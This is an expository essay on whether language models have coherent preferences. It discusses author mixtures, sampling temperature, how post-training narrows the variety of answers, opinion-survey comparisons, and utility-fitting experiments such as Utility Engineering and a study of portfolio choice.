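The agents' names made this easier than it would be in ordinary text, where a model has to infer the source. Grouping similar writers also reintroduces some averaging. Suppose a writer has described her love of rivers and forests, and the text turns to nuclear power. If the training data doesn't include her views on that subject, the model can only use what similar writers say, and they disagree. Its answer would then reflect how common each view is in the group, and its answers to several such questions might form a combination that everyone in the group,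 including her, would reject.

### How rival views survive training

Later experiments removed the help that Joshi and colleagues gave their networks. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) used sequences of two factual statements, with no names or differences in style. Either both statements were true or both had random endings, so the first statement was the only clue to whether the second would be true or random. In the main experiment, 99% of the sequences were true.

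The network memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training data, but it still predicted the true ending even when the first statement was false. It took about 7,500 batches to start separating true sequences from false ones and lowering its confidence after a false statement. In effect, it shifted from behaving like an average author to behaving like a mixture of authors. A model may therefore need a lot of training text before it learns to continue a rare point of view properly.

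Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar effect in Llama 3 8B, a full-sized language model. When a statement followed two false ones, the model gave its correct ending less than a quarter of the probability it gave after two true ones. They also offer evidence that falsehoods cluster. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict. This evidence is indirect because the labels record whether an event happened, and an article can truthfully report that one didn't.

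If the context gives no clue to the author, an ideal predictor should give each rival view a probability equal to its share of the text. In the preprint *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested this with 5,000 mathematical problems. Each appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the largest network in the main experiment gave the correct ones 48.8% of the probability, almost exactly their 50% share. The small shortfall was mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter. When the errors were random, the correct solutions got 59.0%.

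So training preserved consistent disagreement but partly removed scattered mistakes. However, smaller networks showed no preference for correct solutions over random errors, and another consistent false rule lost some of its share, which Krestnikov can't explain. Mathematics also differs from morality in having correct answers. But if moral views behave similarly, a model will retain the coherent outlooks of both a minority and an opposing majority.

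### When the model can't identify the author

A real model can fail to infer what a text's author is like even when the text contains enough information. In an example Andreas gives from a 2022 version of GPT-3, the narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, then two sentences later recalls that she always made it for them in childhood. An author could easily write either statement, but hardly both. Andreas suggests several causes, including that it is hard to learn about authors without labels and that models at the time could take only a limited amount of text into account. Current models make such mistakes less often, but Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) report in *The Persona Selection Model* that when Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, it said no and then corrected itself. They suspect that it had combined two incompatible ideas of the assistant, as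 knowledgeable and as someone who answers no to simple yes-or-no questions about sums.

Models also seem better at keeping broad types of people apart than at imitating individuals. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), models wrote posts and comments while playing 43 assigned characters, and a classifier identified the right character 32.6% of the time, against 2.3% by chance. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) set the model Qwen 3 32B the harder task of writing like each of 50 real bloggers. On a measure of similarity in style, genuine posts by the same blogger scored 0.756 and posts by different bloggers scored 0.626. The imitations scored below 0.626 with every method, including one that gave the model five of the blogger's own posts, so they resembled their targets less than other bloggers'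 posts did. Qwen 3 32B is an assistant, so post-training may partly explain this, and a model can get someone's style wrong and their opinions right. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a few paragraphs are enough to single out one real person.

Training also limits what a model can learn about any one author, because it usually presents documents separately. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. But *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context* (2026) points out that language models don't account for the connection between texts by the same person. In its experiments, giving a model the author's earlier writing improved results on several tasks.

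This weakens the result for the three authors. Suppose each of them compared poverty with freedom in one post, freedom with nature in another, and nature with poverty in a third. No training document would then show which answers came from the same author. Unless the model connected the posts through some habit of style, it would have no reason to let one answer influence the next. If it treated the answers as independent, a third of its conversations would again contain a circle. A mixture of documents protects against contradictions only between opinions that a person expresses in the same document, or in documents that the model can recognise as that person's, and people rarely set out their whole value system in one place.

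### Texts with several voices

Many documents have more than one author. Marks and colleagues note that to predict the next comment in an online discussion, a model has to represent all the participants. The next comment is often by someone who disagrees with the previous commenter, so a good prediction may contradict the comments before it.

Suppose the three authors take part in a discussion in which each answers exactly one of the three questions, and the six ways of dividing the questions among them are equally likely. Two of the six produce three yeses and one produces three noes, so half of these discussions contain a full circle. A model that predicted these discussions perfectly would produce circles half the time, more often than if it answered each question independently. Circles are not a defect in a discussion, where readers can see that different people are speaking, but they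 become one if the model carries the pattern over to a text with a single speaker.

A jointly written text may not show where one author's views end and another's begin. If several people edit an encyclopedia article and settle each dispute by majority, the article may accept two premises and reject their conclusion, as Ana, Ben and Carla did about fish farming. A model that treats the article as one author's work will learn to represent an author with these inconsistent views. The averaging happened before training, so even an ideal predictor would reproduce it.

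### Authors who contradict themselves

Most real authors lie somewhere between Andreas's A-type and O-type. They change their minds, combine criteria in the way that made Nora's holiday preferences circular, or answer carelessly. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) uses "persona" only for a stable, recognisable character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits, and acknowledges that many of the characters a model can play may not meet this standard.

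Suppose each of the three authors follows their own ranking only 90% of the time, independently for each question. An author whose ranking requires two yeses and a no will say yes to everything with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, and no to everything with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. Both patterns are circular, so each author's answers are circular 9% of the time, as are those of an ideal mixture in a single conversation. An average author would say yes to each question with probability (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1)/3, or about 63%, and its answers would be circular about 30% of the time. Pooling the authors would account for about 21 of those 30 percentage points, and the authors' own carelessness for the other nine.

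## How sampling and post-training reduce many views to one

A model's probabilities can preserve every disagreement among the people who wrote its training text, but a user sees only the words sampled from those probabilities. The sampling temperature and the post-training that turns a base model into an assistant both tend to favour common answers over rare ones.

### Low temperature as a majority vote

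If a model gives word x the probability q(x), a program sampling at temperature T picks it with probability

q(x)^(1/T) / Σ q(y)^(1/T),

where the sum covers every word y that could come next. With two possible answers, this raises the odds between them to the power 1/T. Suppose two thirds of authors would answer yes to a question. The odds are 2 to 1 at temperature 1 and 4 to 1 at temperature 0.5, and they grow without limit as the temperature approaches 0. Rare views fade quickly. An answer that 10% of authors would give appears in only about 1% of runs at temperature 0.5.

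Two of the three authors who ranked poverty, freedom and nature likewise said yes to each question. If a model answers yes to each question with probability p in separate conversations, its three answers form a circle with probability p³ + (1 − p)³.

| Temperature | Probability of a yes | Probability of a circle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Towards 0 | 1 | 1 |

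Raising the temperature above 1 doesn't help much, because it makes the answers more random, and choosing between each pair of three options by coin toss produces circular preferences a quarter of the time. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) reports that psychological studies of language models have mostly used temperatures of 0 and 0.7. Researchers who ask each question in a new conversation at those settings are therefore measuring something closer to the majority's answers than to any single author's.

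Within one conversation, an ideal mixture of authors still avoids circular preferences at low temperature, but it can no longer produce all three authors' rankings. The order of the questions determines which ranking is excluded. If the first question is whether poverty comes before freedom, the model always answers yes, which excludes the author who ranks freedom first. If it is whether freedom comes before nature, the same thing happens to the author who ranks nature first.

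Temperature also acts on words rather than opinions. Suppose 60% of authors would answer yes, split evenly between those who begin with "Yes", "Absolutely" and "Certainly", while the other 40% all begin with "No". Each way of agreeing has a probability of only 20%, so at temperature 0 the model writes "No". This is not quite a majority vote, because the model picks the most common wording even if most authors disagree with it.

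### How a model can outplay the people it learned from

Picking the most common answer can help a lot when the writers are trying to get something right. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained separate models on human games from the website Lichess, by players rated up to 1000, up to 1300 and up to 1500. The training data contained only the written moves and results, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings, and the models learned to predict the next character of the record.

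The researchers then had each model play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength, and repeated this at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. At 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500, well above anyone they had learned from. They surpassed those players only at low temperatures. The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, never played above that rating.

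The weakest model chose the move Stockfish rated best 22.6% of the time at temperature 1, 25.1% at 0.75 and 29.6% at 0.001. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of only about two percentage points per position, but by more than five in some. Zhang and colleagues think these are the positions where weak players blunder. If each player blunders in a different way, no single blunder is as common as the good move, and a model that always picks the most common move avoids them all.

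They also proved when this can work. Their theorem assumes that the authors all face the same situations, that each author is equally likely to have supplied any given move, and that the model has learned the resulting mixture perfectly. At temperature 1, the model then plays like someone who hands each move to a randomly chosen player. Its average score is the average of the players' scores, so it can't beat the best of them. At a low enough temperature it can, but only if always choosing the likeliest move beats the best player. (Their formula for temperature differs slightly from the usual one, but it also selects the likeliest answer as the temperature approaches 0.)

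Two cases meet that condition. In one, a single player knows the best move but sometimes plays at random, and low temperature removes the random moves. In the other, different players are good at different things. Suppose one player always finds the best opening move but picks at random in endgames, and another does the reverse. If there are 20 legal moves, the best one has an average probability of 52.5% and each of the others 2.5%, in either phase. A model that picks the most likely move plays both phases perfectly, which neither player can do.

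The most probable answer can even be one that nobody usually gives. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two experts who each prefer a different bad move but sometimes find the same good one. If each expert plays their bad move 55% of the time and the good move 45%, the good move has an average probability of 45% and each bad move only 27.5%. A model that always picks the most probable move will therefore play the good one, which both experts usually miss.

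The model trained on players rated up to 1500 may have failed because those players' games varied too little, and voting preserves a mistake that everyone makes. Zhang and colleagues measured how much players' moves varied in common positions, and found less variety in this model's data than in the data with a lower rating ceiling. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is roughly a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 differs from one rated 2000 in more than carelessness.

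Condorcet had proved a simpler version of the result for juries in 1785. If each juror is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three jurors is right 78% of the time and a majority of eleven is right 92% of the time. If each juror is right less than half the time, adding jurors makes the majority less likely to be right.

### What changes when there is no right answer

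The chess result depends on a single standard, winning, that applies to every player. Zhang and colleagues build this into the theorem by giving each answer one score, regardless of who is judging. But people who disagree about whether poverty matters more than freedom would score the same answers differently. A model that always gives the majority's answer does well by the majority's standard and badly by the minority's, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either standard.

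The model also can't outperform an author who already says exactly what she values, because by her own standard no answer is better than hers. It can outperform a careless author, as with the player who makes random moves. Suppose, as before, that each of the three authors follows their own ranking only 90% of the time. If one of them were the model's only source, temperature 0 would remove every slip and leave a consistent ranking. With all three as sources and each question asked in a new conversation, temperature 0 still removes the slips, but it raises the probability of a circle from about 30% to 100% because the authors disagree with one another.

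If moral questions have right answers, as some philosophers think, a vote might help find them, but only if voters are right more often than wrong and their mistakes are largely independent. People learn their morals from parents, neighbours and books, so they tend to share mistakes. Large majorities in many societies have accepted slavery, for example. Majorities can also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and if there are right answers, at least one of those three majorities must be wrong.

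The example of the two chess experts also looks different in ethics. If the model finds a good move that both experts usually miss, it has made a discovery and deserves some credit. A moral view that ranks first only because everyone finds it tolerable may be a sensible compromise, as a speed limit of 40 km/h can be, but its rank is not evidence that it is correct.

Zhang and colleagues also found that language models answered reading-comprehension questions better at lower temperatures. Anyone can check those answers against the accompanying passage, so the questions are more like chess than like a dispute about abortion.

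### Post-training can work like a low temperature

Users rarely talk to a base model. In the usual form of RLHF, developers train the model to earn high scores from a reward model but penalise it for moving too far from the base model. If b(y) is the base model's probability for answer y, r(y) its score and β the weight of the penalty, the ideal result gives the answer a probability proportional to

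b(y) × e^(r(y)/β).

Suppose the base model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and 60% of raters prefer the first. Under the standard method for fitting scores, the two scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4). The odds between the answers then become (0.6/0.4)^(1/β), which is the temperature formula again, with raters in place of authors and β as the temperature. If β is 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, so the assistant gives the first answer 98% of the time, though only 60% of raters prefer it. Training never reaches this ideal exactly, but the calculation shows how a modest majority can nearly eliminate the other answer without anyone intending it.

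Post-training also affects whether an assistant's preferences are circular, because a reward model only ranks answers to the same prompt. If two thirds of raters prefer a yes to each of the three questions about poverty, freedom and nature, the scores for one question don't constrain the scores for the others. With β at 0.1, the assistant would say yes to each question in more than 99.9% of conversations, so its answers would almost always be circular. A reward model might instead learn something more general, such as how much raters like answers that put poverty first, and apply it to every question that involves poverty. This would connect the scores for the three questions, and the assistant could end up with a consistent ranking that the raters as a group don't have.

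### Base models and assistants as imitators of people

Kang and colleagues compared base models with the assistants made from them and found that post-training does reduce variety in practice. They gave each model the beginning of a real conversation and had it write what the human participant would say next. The conversations came from five collections: one of Reddit discussions, two of people's chats with AI assistants (WildChat and LMSYS-Chat), and two of conversations in which one person helped another plan a trip or book a table (DialOp and MultiWOZ). They used 1,024 conversations from each of the Reddit, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat collections, and each model wrote eight continuations per conversation.

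They measured perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a model, expressed as the number of equally likely words that would give the same uncertainty. A model that imitates people faithfully should have about the same perplexity on their writing as on its own. They also used MAUVE, which compares the whole set of a model's continuations with the human set and equals 1 if the two are indistinguishable. The Vendi score estimates how many of the eight continuations are distinct in meaning. The table gives the Reddit results for four of the pairs, with the base model first and the assistant second.

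| Model | Perplexity of people's comments | Perplexity of its own comments | MAUVE | Different continuations out of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2 → 23.2 | 19.3 → 6.9 | 0.97 → 0.69 | 6.4 → 4.8 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 10.7 → 13.4 | 17.2 → 10.4 | 0.97 → 0.90 | 6.2 → 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 12.9 → 32.2 | 16.5 → 2.8 | 0.97 → 0.77 | 6.4 → 4.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 13.3 → 86.0 | 21.2 → 3.3 | 0.96 → 0.78 | 6.3 → 3.3 |

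The base models predicted people's comments somewhat better than their own, but the assistants predicted their own comments much better than people's. The gap was largest for Qwen3, which developers also trained to reason before answering. The size of the change varied a lot, and Mistral's assistant stayed fairly close to its base model, so the loss of variety depends on how developers do the post-training.

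In the trip-planning conversations, each simulated traveller had a private list of wishes. In one conversation, the helper opened by asking how they were. The real person replied that they were fine, and so did the base model. The assistant's reply also included a request for places that were careful about COVID and had outdoor seating. Messages from people expressed 0.9 wishes on average, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 for base models and 2.8 to 6.6 for assistants.

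The results were less clear in conversations with a fixed purpose. In the restaurant and travel bookings, the base models' MAUVE scores fell to between 0.62 and 0.71, and both Qwen2.5 assistants scored slightly higher than their base models. The Qwen2.5 assistants also matched people better in how often they made a request, gave information or said thanks. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the assistants were told to play the user while the base models continued the text. The measures also concern what people say and how they say it, which isn't enough to infer what they value.

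Kang and colleagues also had an assistant choose among continuations written by a base model, without editing them. When Qwen3's assistant chose among its own base model's Reddit comments, the Vendi score, which measures diversity, was 5.6, compared with 3.3 when the assistant wrote the comments itself. Most of the uniformity therefore seems to come from the assistant's writing rather than its choosing.

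One recommended way to keep separate runs of a base model from speaking as different people is to put a long life story in the prompt. Developers of assistants want the same prompt to produce similar answers in a consistent voice, so after post-training the speaker's personality depends much less on the context.

An assistant with a fixed personality can avoid contradicting itself from one conversation to the next if that personality includes a consistent set of preferences, which is much harder to achieve than a consistent tone.

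### Whose opinions assistants express

Most of the earlier evidence on opinions comes from surveys. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) put questions from American opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and compared each model's distribution of answers with that of the American public. The answers of models trained further on human feedback were less similar to the public's than those of the base models.

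*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* repeated the comparison with newer models and a set of international survey questions. It measures the difference between two sets of answers with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if they are identical and larger the more they differ. After post-training, the larger of two Llama 2 models was further from both American respondents (0.53, up from 0.37) and Japanese respondents (0.55, up from 0.40). The one exception was a personality questionnaire on which the distance between OpenAI's GPT-3 and people fell from 0.60 to 0.44, but the researchers couldn't confirm that the two versions they compared were a base model and the assistant trained from it.

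The same comparison gives reason not to idealise base models. American and Japanese respondents differed by only 0.26, which is less than the distance between Americans and the Llama 2 model even before post-training. Some of that distance may come from the format, since people seldom write survey answers on the internet and a base model has to predict what one would look like.

More recent research distinguishes a model's own answers from its estimates of how people would answer. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares the probability a model assigns to each possible answer with the share of a population it estimates, when asked, would choose that answer. The probabilities tend to concentrate on one or two options, while the estimates are closer to real survey results. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) draws a similar distinction and cites several findings of "persona collapse", in which post-trained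 models give much the same answers whatever identity the prompt assigns them.

An assistant that nearly always gives one answer about abortion may still be able to report, with some accuracy, that the public is split. Post-training has changed which opinion it expresses by default without erasing what it learned about the others. But the shares it reports can look more accurate than they are. When the prompt named no country, Mongolia was the second-closest match to the shares given by the assistant OLMo 3.1 32B, out of 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey. According to *Speak vs. Know*, this is because Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly over the options. A model that gives vague, spread-out estimates will resemble any country whose people are evenly divided.

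Training a model to follow instructions also doesn't have to reduce the variety of its answers. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) found that current post-training makes models worse at adopting different points of view and at matching the spread of people's answers, and leads them to repeat one answer where many are valid. He then developed an alternative, Spectrum Tuning, which trains a model on data from more than 40 sources in which the right response is often a spread of answers. It improved both the model's ability to follow instructions and several kinds of variety.

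### When a model's values go together as a person's do

These surveys compare answers one question at a time, whereas Rozen and colleagues looked at how answers to different questions relate. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges 19 basic values in a circle. People who care a lot about one value tend to care about its neighbours too, and less about the values opposite. For instance, someone who prizes independence usually also likes variety and cares less about conforming.

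The researchers gave six models a standard questionnaire with 57 short descriptions of people, three for each value, and asked each model to rate how similar it was to each person. All 57 descriptions appeared in one context. They did this 300 times with each of five prompts, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7, and computed how strongly each pair of values correlated across the runs. They used the correlations to map the values, then measured how far this map was from the one for 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, with 0 meaning a perfect match.

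When the prompt only told the model to answer the questionnaire, the maps matched poorly. At temperature 0, the distance was 0.92 for GPT-4, 0.87 for Google's Gemini Pro and 0.61 for Llama 3.1 70B. A second prompt, which the researchers call a value anchor, told the model to answer as a person who cares about one thing, such as protecting the environment or obeying all rules and laws. The distances fell to 0.23, 0.11 and 0.10. Giving the model only a name was less effective, with distances of 0.32, 0.71 and 0.45.

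The anchor mentions only one of the 19 values, yet the models also gave high ratings to the values next to that one on the circle and low ratings to those on the far side. They must have learned in training which values tend to occur together in one person. A model of an average author couldn't do this, because it would give the same pooled ratings whichever value was anchored.

Rozen and colleagues conclude from the results with the plain prompt that one can't treat language models as "individuals" with a coherent set of value priorities. Only some of the evidence supports this. With that prompt, some models gave inconsistent answers to questions about the same value, which does count against a coherent individual. Others hardly varied from run to run, but a coherent individual could produce that result too. Someone who filled in the questionnaire 300 times in one afternoon would give nearly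 the same answers each time, and those answers would vary too little to compute meaningful correlations. The map tests whether a model's runs resemble a population of different people, so a perfectly steady character would fail it.

A model can match the human map without being coherent, meaning that its preferences are complete and transitive. A person can value both power and kindness without contradicting herself, even though few people rate both highly. The anchored models reproduced which combinations of values are common. A model that follows these patterns is less likely to produce a combination that no person has, which partly answers the charge that nobody holds a model's views. But it may still rank particular options inconsistently.

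The researchers don't know whether the models learned the pattern from the original text or in post-training. They point out that a person torn between opposite values often feels the strain and gradually settles on one side, whereas a text can present both sides of a dilemma and leave it there. All the models in the study were assistants, so post-training at least hadn't removed their ability to play people with different values. (The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently under the plain prompt.)

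### An average, an author or a character

The survey results suggest that the assistant's usual voice is not an average of the people who wrote the training text, because a faithful average would stay close to the public's views and post-training moved models away from them. A majority vote among those writers would explain why the answers concentrate on a few options, but they would still be the options most people choose. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* cites several studies in which models leaned towards the views of people who are male, White, American, liberal and wealthy. Such people are a minority even in the United States, though they may well have written a large share of the text or influenced the raters.

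RLHF doesn't select a real person and copy their opinions. Many raters score the answers, and the model learns from all of them. A model with a fixed personality could in principle express the views of one author, and the anchored models show that an assistant can play a fairly lifelike individual. But a general lean towards liberal or wealthy respondents doesn't show that any one such person would agree with the whole set of answers.

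The evidence best fits the view that an assistant's character is designed. Kang and colleagues attribute some of assistants' biases to norms that their designers adopted, and say that these norms may not represent all users. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes the training examples as selected for being "helpful, polished, structured, and rater-preferred". That is a fair description of how assistants talk, but almost nobody who posts on Reddit writes that way. If the designers thought carefully about the character's principles, these could be as consistent as any philosopher's, and it wouldn't matter much that no one who wrote the training text had held them.

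Designers can specify only a small part of a value system. They can decide that the assistant should be honest, refuse to help build weapons and present both sides of a dispute about abortion. They are unlikely to have decided whether a town should spend its last €50,000 on a youth worker, a footbridge or the restoration of a pond, and raters may never have compared answers to that question. The assistant will still answer if pressed, and its preference then depends on how it generalises from the character it was given and from what many people have written about such things.

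## Evidence that large models have coherent preferences

Preferences that an assistant has to work out for itself, such as one between a youth worker and a footbridge, could easily conflict. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) looked for such conflicts by having 23 language models choose between possible events. The larger models' choices fitted a single ranking surprisingly well.

### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

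The researchers used 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes. Some involve the model itself, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. Others involve the wider world, such as global poverty falling by 10% or an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each prompt described two outcomes, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". This is a forced choice because the model can't call the two equally good or decline to compare them.

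For most experiments the researchers asked each question ten times at temperature 1. They presented each pair in both orders, because models sometimes favour one answer letter whatever it stands for. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, so they began with a random selection and then concentrated on pairs that looked close and on outcomes that had rarely come up. The models they list are all chat models, so the experiment can't show whether any coherence came from the original text or from post-training.

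To turn the choices into utilities, they used a model that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that the utility of an outcome o varies from answer to answer, following a normal distribution with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). If the utilities of x and y vary independently, the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose a national carbon tax has a mean utility of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and a kayak has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference then has a mean of 1 and a variance of 4.25, so the language model should choose the tax Φ(0.485) of the time, or about 69%.

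The researchers fitted the means and variances to the observed choices, then checked how well these values predicted comparisons left out of the fit. If a language model had a separate, unrelated opinion about every pair, the predictions would be poor, because 500 means and 500 variances can't encode 124,750 unrelated answers. The predictions became steadily more accurate as the models became more capable, with capability measured by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

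### Fewer circles in larger models

Mazeika and colleagues tested completeness and transitivity separately. As a rough measure of completeness, they measured how decisively a model chose between two outcomes when the order of the options changed. Larger models were more decisive. For transitivity, they sampled trios of outcomes and computed the probability that the model's choices would be circular. Random choices would be circular 25% of the time, but in the largest models the probability was below 1%.

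The two results are connected, because an indecisive chooser produces circles even if its underlying utilities are consistent. Suppose three outcomes have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 1. Thurstone's formula then gives a 76% chance of choosing the better of two neighbouring outcomes and a 92% chance of choosing the best over the worst. If the three choices are independent, they form a circle about 10% of the time. Some of the extra circles in small models may therefore come from more erratic choices rather than from values that conflict more.

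A rate just below 1% would still leave many circles. The 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million trios, and 1% of those is about 207,000. Some of these circles would be sampling noise and disappear when the model answers again.

### Utilities inside the model and in its choices

There would be little reason to call the ranking the model's own if it existed only in the fitted numbers, so the researchers looked for it in the model's internal state. They trained linear predictors to estimate an outcome's mean utility and variance from that state as the model read a description of the outcome alone. In the larger models, these estimates explained the choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. So the internal state contains some information about how much the model favours an outcome before the model compares that outcome with anything. The predictors may partly have picked up how pleasant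 an event sounds, much as a single unit in the network trained on Amazon reviews tracked whether a reviewer was pleased.

*Utility Engineering* tested whether language models' utilities follow expected utility theory, which says that a gamble's utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Some gambles stated the probabilities, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and others left the model to estimate them. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should be close to the weighted average of the utilities of each possible Democratic candidate winning. In both kinds of test, more capable models came closer to the weighted average.

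Another test used 20 small scenarios, each with two starting points that could lead to a good or a bad ending with different probabilities. Larger models tended to value the starting points according to their likely endings. When the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for instance by having hard work reduce the chance of a promotion, the models' valuations matched the likely endings much less well. The models apparently relied on what each starting point usually leads to, and not only on how attractive it sounded.

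Finally, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is good evidence that the utilities help predict behaviour outside the A-or-B format, though imperfectly.

Preferences can be coherent on any given day and still conflict over time. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and a larger or smaller sum later, its choices fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a sum falls quickly over the first months of delay and more slowly afterwards. People often discount this way too, and it makes them change their plans. Suppose someone divides any sum due in t months by 1 + 0.1t. They prefer $1,000 now to $1,050 in a month, which they value at about $955. But they prefer $1,050 in 25 months (valued at $300)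 to $1,000 in 24 months (valued at $294). Two years later, the $1,000 will be available immediately, and they will want to take it instead.

### Indifferent, or unable to compare

When GPT-4o has no clear preference, it often answers "A" whichever outcome comes first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often answers "B". Averaging the answers over both orders turns either habit into a 50–50 split. Mazeika and colleagues argue that the models use a fixed letter to express indifference, and they found that the fitted utilities predict new choices much better with this averaging.

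But a fixed letter could also mean that the model can't compare the two outcomes, as Nora couldn't compare the coast with the mountains. Philosophers distinguish these cases by improving one option slightly. Someone who finds two holidays exactly equal will prefer either one once it includes a free breakfast, but someone who can't compare them may still have no preference. Averaging treats the two cases alike, so the fitted ranking shows a tie even where the model can't compare the outcomes.

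Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found some evidence of indifference, at least in financial choices. They asked twelve models to choose between two investment portfolios labelled by letter. When the portfolios were identical, several models picked the same letter almost every time. This habit had little effect when the portfolios differed clearly, as one would expect if the models used the letter to break ties. It is less clear whether choosing by letter would also indicate indifference between options as unlike as a kayak and a carbon tax.

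### What happens when a model may stay neutral

The most widely discussable part of *Utility Engineering* concerns the value of human lives. The researchers asked about different numbers of lives in different countries and fitted a curve to each country's utilities,

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of lives. They then worked out which numbers had equal utility. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

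When utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives saved, a slight preference can produce a large exchange rate. If the coefficient a is the same for both countries, a rate of ten to one means that replacing American lives with the same number of Japanese lives adds as much utility as saving ten times as many people. A model whose choices depend little on the number of lives would therefore seem to value nationality highly even if nationality hardly affected its choices.

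Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice was responsible. They had GPT-4o compare lives in every pair of the same 11 countries, once on a four-point scale that required a preference and once on a five-point scale with a neutral middle. The four-point scale produced a hierarchy of countries. On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose the neutral answer for every pair. (Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so this isn't an exact repetition.)

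*Utility Engineering* already contains a possible reply. It notes that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people when asked directly, and argues that the preference shows only in the overall pattern of its choices. On this view, the neutral answer is politeness and the forced choice reveals the underlying preference. Khan and colleagues think the forced-choice format largely creates the preference. Their experiment doesn't rule out the first explanation, but it makes the exchange rates a poor guide to what GPT-4o would do when it can decline to choose. An assistant usually can decline, but not if, for example, it has to allocate the last seats on a rescue flight.

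Valuing all lives equally and ranking them by country are both complete and transitive preferences, so each is coherent. But the model has both, and the answer format determines which one appears. This part of the criticism also applies only to lives in different countries, and doesn't challenge the finding that preferences among the other outcomes are rarely circular.

Khan and colleagues also found instability when they put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models and changed only the order of the answer options, or whether the model replied with a number or in words. The answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries. In another test, models compared cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values. Asking for an explanation before the rating significantly changed the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions.

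Mazeika and colleagues had found much more consistent preferences in their own checks. They translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the request, relabelled the options, and placed the questions after long passages about software. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini remained highly correlated across these versions. But every version still asked for a choice between two options, whereas Khan and colleagues changed the kind of answer the model could give. The ranking seems to change less when the wording changes than when the answer format does.

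### Choosing between portfolios

Buchanan and Foster's experiment is narrower but easier to check, and it includes newer models, such as Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Google's Gemma 4. Each model chose between two portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely returns vary. The model answered with one letter, without reasoning first. For the seven models with public weights, the researchers read the scores for "A" and "B" directly. For the other five, they relied mostly on repeated answers. They presented each pair in both orders and took half the difference between the two results, which cancels any constant advantage for one letter.

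Twelve models were tested for transitivity on trios in which a model's first two choices implied the third. Random choices would pass half the time. Four models passed every time, seven passed at least 95.7% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Haiku passed 85.7% of the time. All twelve also favoured a portfolio with a higher return and less risk over one that was worse on both counts.

The models' choices roughly followed a simple utility function,

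V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ the standard deviation and β the model's aversion to risk. All twelve were averse to risk, but β ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose one portfolio has a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has 12% and 35%. The second is better for any β below about 0.0056, so the formula has Qwen choosing the second and Ministral the first. Both are coherent, and they would invest the same person's savings quite differently.

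Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others should not affect the choice between the original two, but it did. The order of those two usually stayed the same while the strength of the preference changed. The researchers' index equals 1 if the odds between the two stay the same. It ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. For a single comparison, 0.122 would mean that the odds had changed about fifteenfold, and 0.920 would mean a change of about 17%.

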